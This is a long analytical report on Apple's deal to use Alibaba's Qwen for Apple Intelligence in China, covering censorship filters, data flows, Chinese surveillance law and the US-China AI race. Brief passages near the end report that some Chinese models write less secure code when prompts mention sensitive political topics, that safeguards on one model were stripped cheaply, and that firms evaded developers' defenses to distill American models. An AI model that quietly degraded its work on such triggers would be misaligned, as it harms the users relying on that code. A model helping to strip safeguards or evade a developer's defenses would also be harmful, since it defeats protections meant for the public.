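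The difference matters because someone has to pay for the computing power each answer uses. If Apple pays, heavy use of Qwen would increase Alibaba's cloud revenue, the benefit that the analyst Catherine Lim thought American opposition had put at risk. If Alibaba pays, a popular feature could lose money for some time, though the company might accept that to gain users.

Investors have reacted to news of the partnership three times. When Alibaba's chairman confirmed it in February 2025, the news added to what Yang called a "searing rally" in the company's shares. The deal's effect is hard to separate from that of enthusiasm for Chinese AI, which was already pushing the price up after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had impressed investors that winter. In May, the shares were still up more than 40 percent for the year.

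The fall of up to 4.8 percent in Alibaba's shares that month, after the New York Times report, is easier to connect with Apple, but the deal does not explain all of it. An index of large Chinese companies fell by up to 1.4 percent the same day, and Alibaba's shares had already been declining because its quarterly revenue had disappointed investors. In July 2026, news of the regulator's approval lifted Alibaba's American shares by about 4 percent.

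The moves in May 2025 and July 2026 were similar in size and opposite in direction, which suggests that investors thought the partnership was worth something to Alibaba. The moves do not measure its full value, because by July 2026 the plan had been public for 17 months and investors were reacting mainly to a lower risk that it would fail. Investors also had no payment terms from which to calculate that value.

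### What Beijing gains

Chinese officials have left most of the public explanation to the companies and the state press. The October reports in Xinhua and China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, quote Alibaba's chief executive and relay statements from the two companies, but neither quotes a government official. Xinhua's headline calls the deal a "landmark partnership", and its article describes the July registrations as a "key regulatory move". China Daily presents the deal as progress in Apple's effort to bring generative AI to China. Neither article mentions the objections in Washington or the limits on what Chinese chatbots may answer. Readers would think the deal was a business matter and the government's role was to allow it.

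The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, has a different interest, because Alibaba owns it. It disclosed this in its July report on the approval, which Daring Fireball quoted in *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). The newspaper wrote that the regulator had granted Apple a "long-awaited licence", while Xinhua wrote that the authorities had completed a "filing". Xinhua's word makes the procedure sound more routine than it is, since Apple could not launch without it. The ownership also matters for the newspaper's October report that Apple had received network permits for two Alibaba models. That report was good news for Alibaba, though Apple's announcement two weeks later was consistent with it.

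The government has given general reasons for vetting generative AI. The stated aims of the 2023 rules from the CAC and six other agencies include the healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organizations. The strongest Chinese argument is that a service able to write text and answer questions for tens of millions of people can spread falsehoods or expose private information, so a government may reasonably examine it first. Beijing can also say that it did not single out Apple, since Huawei and other domestic companies had to register too. But the Chinese government's definition of the public interest includes limits on political speech, which are a large part of what American critics object to.

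Judging from the arrangement itself, Beijing probably benefits in several ways. Chinese iPhone users get an assistant from a company that the government can supervise directly. A domestic model also gains a prominent customer, which supports the national goal of leadership in AI, and it reaches users through a product that Chinese consumers already want.

Beijing also has an interest in keeping Apple's factories and suppliers in China, which gives it a reason to let the company succeed. In mid-October 2026, China Daily ran headlines in which Cook credited Chinese developers and manufacturing with a crucial role in the folding iPhone Duo and called it "manufactured exclusively in China". The South China Morning Post had reported on Apple's network permits that same week. No available evidence shows that the government gave the permits in exchange for production or praise, but Cook had been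 cultivating the relationship. Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* reports that he mentioned attending a state dinner in April when he said he was "very optimistic" about relations between the two countries.

Helping Apple has a drawback for Beijing, because Huawei leads the Chinese phone market and is central to the country's technological ambitions. If Counterpoint is right, a successful Apple Intelligence will reduce Huawei's advantage. The long delay before approval gave Huawei and other domestic brands time to offer AI features that Apple could not. That may have been deliberate, or a side effect of a slow review and poor relations with Washington. In either case, Beijing could wait longer than Apple or Alibaba, because Chinese consumers had other phones with AI and Apple kept making and selling iPhones in the country without Apple Intelligence.

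## What Alibaba and the Chinese state can see and change

The partnership gives Beijing a domestic company to supervise, but Alibaba can read only what an iPhone sends it. Most of the first features seem to run on the phone with Apple's own models. If a user chooses Qwen, the question and any attached document go to Alibaba's servers, where the Chinese authorities can demand them. Apple's test software also describes a "security mechanism" from a local company, which probably limits what Apple's own models will write. There is better evidence that the Chinese state can influence the answers on these phones than that it can read everything people type.

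### Apple's models and Qwen

Reports began giving Qwen a central role before Apple announced the arrangement. In August, for example, 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) called Qwen the suite's underlying AI capability.

Apple's October announcement gave Qwen a smaller role. Apple said that Qwen would be part of some Apple Intelligence experiences, while Apple's own generative models drive the suite as a whole (极果, *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂*, 2026). The regulatory filings fit this description. According to 极果, Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator each have their own filing number. 王's *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* (2026) identifies the company behind the Apple filing as Apple's technology development subsidiary in Shanghai.

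Apple's wording and the filings are both evidence against calling Qwen the system's backbone. But Apple has not explained which steps of a request its own models handle and which go to Alibaba in the three features that offer Qwen.

Apple's own features also seem to run on the phone. On the day of the announcement, 爱范儿's *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026) reported that all of them run on the device, so users do not have to upload personal data to Apple's servers. The tool that removes objects from photos, for example, uses three specialized models to recognize the object, find its edges and fill in the background. But 极果 wrote that Apple had not said how it divides work between the phone and the cloud or where it processes data.

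Other evidence supports the on-device account. Counterpoint Research pointed out that the July clearance was specifically for on-device AI. The Chinese release also lacks Image Playground and the newer Genmoji, which would make sense if Apple's cloud is unavailable in China. 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) explained in August that Apple's newest system generates images and Genmoji with a dedicated cloud model. DoNews' *一文看清楚* (2026) relayed a test of the November beta in which an iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably hot during continuous use of the AI features. On-device computing would heat the phone, although test software often runs hot anyway.

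### The model Apple trained for China

Apple probably uses different models in China than it does elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026) carried a Reuters report of 14 August in which three unnamed people said Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China, developed in partnership with Alibaba, which supported the training. Neither company responded to requests for comment. 爱范儿 wrote in October that it had also learned of joint training, but did not name a source.

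Reuters could not establish what the model would do alongside Qwen, but the October announcement suggests that it would provide the basic features. 爱范儿 reported that Apple had adapted its own models for the Chinese market for this purpose, and the model Reuters described is presumably one of them. Apple has not confirmed this.

In August 爱范儿 used Apple's work with Google as a guide to what Alibaba's "support" might mean. For its latest global models, Apple decided on the architecture, training process and privacy protections, while Google contributed model technology and computing power. In China, Alibaba might have prepared Chinese text, supplied computers, tested the answers or used a larger model to generate examples for Apple's smaller one to learn from. Reuters did not report whether Apple based its model on Qwen or where the model's initial parameters came from.

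Helping to train Apple's model would not let Alibaba see what people later type. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, and when it runs on a phone, data leaves the phone only if the surrounding software sends it. But training does shape the model's answers. If Apple built its model on Qwen or trained it on Qwen's output, the model may have picked up Qwen's treatment of political subjects, which would remain even with the Qwen option switched off. Nobody outside the companies has shown that this happened.

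The China model may also be fairly small. Apple's global family includes on-device models with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, 爱范儿 explained. The larger one stays in the phone's storage, and the phone loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters it needs for each request. 快科技 wrote that a more capable on-device model would need a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory and further review in China. If the first release uses only the smaller kind, Apple has a practical reason to offer Qwen for composing text and answering broad questions.

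*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* states that Apple must let the Chinese government approve continuing updates to the AI models, though it doesn't cite a rule or an official. This power would let officials delay an improvement or ask for changes without seeing any user's requests. 爱范儿 reports that Apple uses several Qwen models, depending on the task, and plans to keep updating them. Tests from December may therefore soon be out of date.

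### Baidu's image search

In June, researchers examining the second beta of iOS 27 found a component for outside search providers that named "Baidu Visual Search", according to IT之家's *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身* (2026). The feature appeared in the November beta. When users hold down the camera button to open Visual Intelligence, they can choose to ask, translate or search. DoNews reported that Qwen handles "Ask" and that Baidu is the default provider for "Search", which looks for similar pictures. Some apps, such as the shopping app Dewu, can add their own results.

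Baidu needs the picture, or at least a mathematical description of it, to find similar ones. Apple and Alibaba's October promises concern Qwen. The accounts of the announcement include no similar promise from Baidu about keeping pictures or training on them, and no information on whether the phone asks before each search. This gap is significant because a photo of a street or a document can reveal as much as a written question.

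### The security mechanism and censorship

In mid-2025, BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described an arrangement that Bloomberg had reported that February. The on-device models would remain Apple's, but Alibaba would add a layer on top to censor material the government objected to. Apple had not confirmed any such layer.

The first evidence from Apple's own software came in August 2026, in the fifth beta of iOS 27. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) summarized text in the code apparently meant for users in mainland China. According to this text, the phone would process requests itself, without sending them to Apple or to the local company providing the required security mechanism. The phone would also download and update the mechanism automatically.

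This fits the 2025 reports, which also describe Apple's models running on the phone alongside a component from a Chinese company. TechNode noted that the text did not name the company or explain what the mechanism does. The earlier reports make Alibaba the most likely provider. The most likely purpose is filtering, because Chinese regulators treat political content as a security matter.

According to TechNode's summary of the beta text, requests stay on the phone and neither company receives them. 快科技, summarizing the same text, wrote that the phone handles requests locally "first", which would allow it to send some elsewhere. TechNode's account is more reassuring, but it describes test software from four months before the launch.

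Apple needed some kind of filter to comply with Chinese rules. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, turns such demands into tests. It calls for providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. A filter on a phone could compare each prompt and answer with such a keyword list, or use a small model trained to recognize forbidden subjects. It would need to contact a server only to fetch updates.

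Automatic updates would let the provider add names and phrases to the filter after a protest or political scandal, without waiting for a new version of iOS. It isn't known whether Apple reviews these changes or could refuse one.

The beta text also said Apple would collect information anonymously and share it in aggregate. TechNode's summary does not specify what information Apple would share or with whom. If the shared information included counts of blocked prompts, the recipient could learn which forbidden subjects interest users without learning who the users are.

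Developers have been able to try the features since 4 November, but a limited search found no published test of politically sensitive prompts. The test that DoNews relayed covered office writing, menus and photo editing. Public evidence therefore doesn't show what the filter blocks, or even whether the November beta contains the mechanism described in August.

### Three requests, step by step

A notification summary is the simplest case. When messages arrive from a group chat, Apple's model on the phone condenses them into one line for the lock screen. If reports that this happens entirely on the phone are correct, Alibaba receives nothing. No source explains whether the security mechanism checks summaries, or whether the phone would show the original messages if the mechanism blocked a summary. The summary adds little to what the state can already see, because a Chinese messaging company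 may well have the messages on its own servers.

A question about a PDF takes a different path if the user involves Qwen. For example, someone might open an employment contract and ask Siri how much notice they must give.

1. Siri judges whether to call on Qwen.
2. The phone asks for permission to send the question and the document.
3. If the user agrees, both go to Alibaba's servers.
4. A Qwen model reads them and writes an answer.
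5. Siri shows the answer without opening another app.

Alibaba's servers must have the text in readable form at the fourth step, even if it is encrypted on the way. The published accounts do not establish whether the phone sends the whole PDF, whether it hides the user's network address, how long Alibaba keeps the file, or whether Apple's own model would attempt an answer if the user refused permission. 极果 advised readers with medical records, contracts or private chats to check the permission prompt before continuing.

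Suppose a user of Writing Tools wants an article about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a subject that Chinese platforms censor heavily. If they choose "Compose with Qwen", the prompt goes to Alibaba, whose service must follow the content rules. Qwen will probably refuse or give a version acceptable to the government. Alibaba may also have to suspend the user's service, keep records and report to the authorities, because the 2023 measures require providers to act against people who use a service for illegal activities. There is no public evidence that Alibaba has reported anyone for an iPhone request.

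If a user only wants an article they have already written proofread, Apple's model should do the work on the phone. The security mechanism might block the request or ignore text that the user wrote. According to TechNode's summary, the local company would not receive the text in either case, so the phone could censor a request without anyone monitoring the user.

### What the assurances cover

Apple shows permission prompts, and Alibaba has promised not to train on users' requests. The agreement also rules out using the requests for advertising or for tracking users' behavior, 爱范儿 reported. These limits on commercial use are meaningful, but the October accounts don't mention a promise to delete the requests, and a company can keep data for months without training on it.

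Apple's short-lived August guide for Macs required users to have their own Qwen account. Lovejoy, in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, called this a "fairly significant clue" that Apple's usual privacy protections would not apply. He was right that an account makes anonymous use harder. He also inferred that the preference for Chinese models was likely meant to let the government monitor usage, but the guide did not say so.

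The October terms let users sign in through Apple instead. Apple's sign-in service can hide a user's email address from another company, but it normally gives that company a stable identifier, so Alibaba could link a user's requests even without knowing their name. 王 describes signing in as part of switching Qwen on, and no account of the announcement mentions a way to use Qwen without signing in.

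The closest comparison is Apple's use of ChatGPT outside China, since 王 observed that "Compose with Qwen" replaces "Compose with ChatGPT". When Apple introduced the ChatGPT option in 2024, it said that people could use ChatGPT without an account, that Apple would obscure their IP addresses, and that OpenAI would not store their requests. OpenAI's data policies applied instead to users who connected a ChatGPT account.

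| | Private Cloud Compute | ChatGPT, outside China | Qwen, in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers the request | Apple's models, on servers from Apple or Google | OpenAI | Alibaba |
| Does the phone ask first? | No, Apple treats it as part of its own system | Yes | Yes |
| Account with the provider | None | Optional | Sign-in through Apple or a Qwen account |
| Storage | Apple says it keeps nothing | None without an account, according to Apple | No public promise found |
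| Training on requests | No | No, for people without an account | No, according to Alibaba |
| Outside inspection | Researchers can examine the server software | Nothing comparable | None announced |

Private Cloud Compute offers the strongest protection in the table because users rely less on promises. Apple publishes its server software so that outside researchers can look for faults. Lovejoy wrote that the Google machines used for Siri AI must meet matching privacy requirements. ChatGPT and Qwen users must trust the company that receives the request, and Qwen users have fewer published assurances.

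Apple's private cloud protects requests to Apple's models but cannot control what Alibaba does on its own servers. In August, 爱范儿 noted that there was no public information on whether Apple would use this cloud design in China. But 新浪网's *苹果AI接入阿里千问隐私怎么保？* (2026) may have reassured some Chinese readers by claiming that on-device processing and private cloud computing together protect people who use Qwen.

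### Chinese laws on access to data

Alibaba's promises cannot override Chinese law, and several laws give the authorities ways to obtain data.

The Data Security Law of 2021 addresses such requests most directly. It requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need their data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support and to keep network logs for at least six months. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law lets state security officers consult and collect relevant files and data in espionage cases.

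Critics in Washington most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. A company asked to help probably couldn't tell the user or Apple.

The 2023 measures on generative AI add supervision of the service itself. Providers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply technical and data support. These duties apply to Apple as well as Alibaba because Apple's Shanghai subsidiary registered Apple Intelligence.

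These laws also contain limits. The Data Security Law requires agencies to follow approval procedures when they collect data, and the intelligence law requires officials to respect people's rights. The 2023 measures forbid AI providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user. American authorities also compel companies to hand over data. The main difference is that an American company can challenge a demand it considers improper in a court independent of the government, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

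A legal order can obtain only data that a company has or can start collecting. Alibaba would have nothing to hand over for the notification summary. It could hand over whatever it had kept for the contract, and the authorities might also ask it to save a particular person's future requests. Apple's subsidiary could not hand over text that never left a phone, though officials could press Apple to change its software as a condition of further approvals. The answer to the House committee's question about what Apple would share with Alibaba therefore depends on the feature.

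Under these laws, users cannot rely on Alibaba to refuse the authorities. None of this evidence proves that the authorities will collect iPhone users' requests on a large scale, and the 2025 White House memo's claim about Alibaba's customer data remains unverified.

### What happened with iCloud

Apple has already let a Chinese company handle its customers' data. On 28 February 2018, it transferred iCloud operations for mainland accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. iCloud stores photos, documents and phone backups. Apple said that new Chinese laws required the change and that it had argued against applying them to iCloud.

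Apple also began to store the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Chinese authorities had previously needed to go through the American legal system to get an account's contents, but could now use their own, Nellis and Cadell of Reuters reported in *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China* (2018). Apple said it kept control of the keys and had not created a back door.

Three years later, *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, New York Times, 2021) reported that Apple had made GCBD the legal owner of the data. American law restricted what Apple could give Chinese law enforcement, but the authorities could now ask GCBD for the data. In the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple had provided no iCloud contents to the Chinese authorities and had challenged 42 requests. In the three years afterward, it provided contents in nine cases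 and challenged three requests. The reporters found no proof that the government had broken into the system. Apple told them it had never compromised the security of its users or their data.

The nine cases show that moving data under Chinese control changed what happened when the authorities asked for it. They don't suggest mass surveillance, although Apple did not disclose how many accounts they involved. Apple opposed the new iCloud rules but complied with them to stay in the market. It would probably find it hard to take a firmer position over Qwen, which is less important to its business.

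In some ways, Qwen exposes less than iCloud. It receives individual requests that users choose to send, while an iCloud backup can hold years of personal data. Many people who hesitate to show Qwen a photo already keep it in iCloud. But Apple says it controls the iCloud encryption keys, and it has no similar control over a document that Alibaba must read to answer a question.

The iCloud arrangement may matter more if Apple brings its cloud models to China. BGR wrote in 2025 that server-based features would rely on Apple's iCloud partner there. Counterpoint Research also expected that a local cloud company would have to hold the data, but said the exact requirements were unclear. Siri AI draws on emails, messages and on-screen content, and outside China it sends some of that to Private Cloud Compute. To offer the same assistant on the mainland, Apple would have to run more of it on the phone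 or persuade users that its protections still work in a data center that a Chinese company controls.

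## Whether the deal helps China in the AI contest with the United States

Greg Allen argued in 2025 that American companies should not help Chinese ones "run faster". Alibaba's biggest handicap is probably a shortage of advanced chips, which Apple does not supply. The deal could still help Alibaba in smaller ways, by giving it income, user data, a larger audience, technical know-how or a better reputation. Based on the public evidence, the deal strengthens Alibaba against its Chinese rivals more than it strengthens China against the United States.

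### The state of the contest in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the start of 2026. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cited the estimate to the House Select Committee on China in April.

The gap may now be smaller in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Mythos Preview's developer had held it back five months earlier as too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited this result in a joint report in November and warned against assuming that Chinese models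 were still six months behind in such areas. But five months is close to seven, and the committees' chairmen were arguing for action against Chinese models. A limited search found no measurement of the overall gap from late 2026.

Qwen competes in the market for open-weight models, where Chinese developers lead. Anyone can download and run these models, and Alibaba releases many of its own this way. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the November report. The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. These figures cover all Chinese developers, but The News reported in March that Alibaba's models were among the leaders in the usage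 rankings.

How much the iPhone deal matters depends partly on what the two countries are competing for. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, argued before the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any mental task. A chatbot on Chinese iPhones matters little if the contest is over who builds the most capable model, but it matters more if the contest is over who uses AI most widely.

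### Chips and China's response

American policy has constrained China most directly by limiting its access to computing power. From October 2022, companies needed a federal license to send the most advanced chips to China and could expect a refusal. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article first published in Fortune, regulators have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, which is now on the Pentagon's list of companies tied to the Chinese military. The approvals mean that Washington has let Alibaba buy hardware far more useful for AI development than anything in the Apple deal, though they do not show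 that the chips arrived.

Chinese companies have also obtained computing power that Washington did not approve. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, another research group, attributes a quarter of China's total to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centers. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's creator, have trained models this way in Southeast Asia, according to the Fortune article.

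An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets these data centers. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The centers must also identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A criticism in the Fortune article is that the rule still controls the chips and not their rental. A bill that the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January would let the Commerce Department control remote access, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

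China has responded to the controls partly by evading them and partly by needing fewer chips. Its Ministry of State Security, the main intelligence service, has made getting around them a national priority, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Fortune article. In April the House Select Committee on China noted that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three Chinese developers, had concentrated on smaller models that use computing power efficiently. The committee argued that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, American chips and capabilities taken from American models. According to *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), Beijing wants to end that dependence by controlling everything from chips to applications.

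China has also gone "all in" on open models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. When developers publish their models, others can build on them without repeating the expensive training. The commission believes this helps Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite having fewer chips.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models

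Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs less than training from scratch, and Just Security, a law and policy site, describes it as well established and often legitimate. The American complaint is that Chinese companies have done it without permission, using fraudulent accounts and other ways around the developers' defenses.

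OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of this in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. The companies had collected billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called this practice, known as distillation, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the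 companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, making the accusation more specific than the White House's in April. The advisory does not establish how much of Qwen's ability came from American models, and Alibaba would have been a strong developer without them. Apple confirmed the partnership less than eight weeks after three American security agencies publicly accused Alibaba of taking capabilities from American companies, including OpenAI and Google, which also supply Apple.

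### Data and money

If Alibaba broke its promise not to train on iPhone users' requests, the requests would help it most with everyday tasks. They show what people want from an assistant, which documents and photos they ask about, and when they ask again because an answer disappointed them. Alibaba already gets this kind of information from users of its Qwen app.

The requests would do less to close the gap with American models, because users who ask difficult questions do not supply the correct answers. If the American agencies are right, Chinese developers have found a better source of answers in the American models.

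*Two Loops* offers a better argument for the value of data from everyday use. According to the News's summary, as China deploys AI in factories, logistics and robotics, the resulting data helps improve the models. Records of how machines behave in a particular factory are hard to get any other way. The commission's argument applies only weakly to Qwen on the iPhone, because questions typed into a phone are much easier to get.

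Revenue is harder to judge because the payment terms have not been published. If Apple paid Alibaba $10 a year for each of the 95 million capable iPhones in Counterpoint's estimate, whether or not the owner used Qwen, Alibaba would receive $950 million a year. That is close to what ByteDance already spends each year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. These assumptions are generous, and actual payments could be far lower.

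Even $950 million might not change much. The House report describes leading Chinese developers as operating at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Alibaba can also draw on its shopping and cloud businesses. Apple's money would add to Alibaba's AI budget, but the program does not depend on it.

Any payment from Apple also helps only if Alibaba can use it to buy or rent computing power. American approval of H200 sales makes that easier than it was in 2025, while the November rule makes renting chips abroad harder. The payment's strategic value therefore depends heavily on US government decisions.

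Serving iPhone users also takes up chips that Alibaba could use for something else. Answering questions takes less advanced hardware than training a leading model, so Alibaba can probably do much of this work on chips it would not use for training. But a company short of computing power does not gain from every additional user, especially if those users pay nothing.

### Users

Alibaba said in January 2026 that its Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users. One new user from each of the 95 million capable iPhones would nearly double that audience, to 195 million, but the real increase will be much smaller because many owners will leave Qwen switched off and some already use the app. Nobody has published figures for either group, so the table below assumes that half the people who enable Qwen on an iPhone already used the app.

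| Share of capable iPhones on which Qwen is enabled | iPhones with Qwen | New users, if half already used it | Increase on 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 million | 4.75 million | About 5% |
| 25% | 23.75 million | 11.9 million | About 12% |
| 50% | 47.5 million | 23.75 million | About 24% |

Qwen's audience has probably grown since January, which would lower these percentages, while sales of new iPhones since July would raise them. Some people also own two phones, and someone who tries Qwen once is worth less to Alibaba than someone who uses it every day.

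An increase of 12 or even 24 percent would be good for Alibaba but would do much less for China's position against the United States. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, so many of Qwen's new users would otherwise use a Chinese competitor such as DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao. China as a whole gains only if the iPhone feature leads people to start using AI or to use it more. Some surely will, but phones from Huawei, Xiaomi and others already have built-in AI.

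### Know-how and reputation

Apple and Alibaba may also have learned from each other while training Apple's model for China, though the Reuters report on AsiaOne does not describe what either learned. Much of the know-how could have gone to Apple, which had less experience with Chinese text and Chinese content rules.

If Alibaba learned how Apple fits a capable model into a phone, it could use the method on other companies' phones. But Alibaba already publishes small models that run on phones and laptops, so it already had some expertise. The concern would be more serious if Apple had shared the global models it built with Google's technology, but none of the reporting on the deal suggests that it did.

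Apple's separate model may also limit Alibaba's gains. Reuters wrote that it would give Apple more control over its AI features in China. Customers have less reason to turn to Qwen if Apple's model can handle more of their requests.

Reputation is a more plausible benefit. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was already promoting the company with the partnership in February 2025, when he told an audience in Dubai that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us."

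Foreign businesses have reason to discount Apple's endorsement of Qwen, because Apple was choosing only among Chinese companies. Its decision shows that Qwen met its standards and suited its needs in China better than DeepSeek or Baidu, but not that Apple prefers Qwen to the best American models. Airbnb's use of Qwen in the United States is arguably a better advertisement, because Airbnb could have chosen almost any model in the world.

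The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in June that wide adoption of Chinese models abroad gives the Communist Party leverage over the countries that depend on them, even if Beijing does nothing to exploit it (CNAS, 2026). The Apple deal adds little to that risk directly, since Qwen will serve the Chinese market, but it makes Apple more dependent on a Chinese model.

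### How much changes when Qwen is already free to download

Defenders of the deal can argue that it makes little difference because Qwen is already popular and many versions are free to download. If the United States banned the partnership, people would keep the copies they have, foreign companies could still adapt the models, and researchers could still learn from them. This argument is convincing with regard to Qwen's quality and its spread outside China.

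The argument is less convincing about Alibaba's business. Someone who downloads Qwen can run it without paying Alibaba, creating an account or sending the company any data. The iPhone feature works through Alibaba's own service, which gives the company a direct relationship with users. That makes the deal more valuable to Alibaba than the popularity of its free models would suggest, though most of these users are people in China whom it could already reach.

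### The House investigation

While Apple waited for approval in China, two House committees were examining why American companies used Chinese models in the United States. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, announced the joint investigation on 29 April 2026. They began with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the Chinese developers of concern.

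In July, the chairmen also requested information from the food delivery company DoorDash. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded with *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in which industry experts said the request was political, reflected American fears of losing technological dominance, and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The point about costs has some force, because the chairmen's own evidence shows that price is a major reason companies choose Chinese models.

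All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The 50-page report of 20 November describes how they use Chinese models:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
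- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them could take up to six months, but the company could drop most of the others almost immediately.

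The evidence shows that well-known American companies use Chinese models for important work, but the evidence that these models would be hard to remove is weaker. The chairmen compare the situation to the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. DoorDash's answer suggests that most of its models would be much easier to replace than equipment on a cell tower. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt and rename one without disclosing where it came from. Cursor's case supports this argument.

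The report also includes evidence about security. A July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required bidders to integrate DeepSeek, and a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so military use does not by itself prove that the developer cooperated. The report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny reports that removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cost an estimated $4,400. These are good reasons to test a model before using it in a bank or a power plant, but they have little bearing on whether Alibaba gains from the iPhone deal.

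The report's 12 recommendations include an effort to build competitive American open-weight models, a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quoted Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, who thought the report was important because it explained the risk of the United States not competing seriously in low-cost open models.

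The committees did not examine Apple, and the accounts by IANS, Smalley and Bot Mutiny do not mention the company. The investigation focused on Chinese models in American companies' products and systems, which may explain why it did not cover an iPhone feature for mainland China. The report also has a classified annex.

### Airbnb's choice and Apple's

Airbnb and Apple both use Qwen, but for different reasons, and Alibaba benefits differently from each. Airbnb could have bought American models but chose Qwen. The House report identifies price, performance and ease of customization as the main attractions of Chinese models. Apple could not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it needed a Chinese partner to launch there.

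Airbnb told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had not paid any. The committees acknowledged that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will go directly to China. Apple has an agreement with Alibaba, and Qwen requests from iPhones go to Alibaba's servers. Apple gives Alibaba more in those respects than Airbnb does, but Airbnb does more to spread Chinese AI into the American economy, which was the chairmen's main concern.

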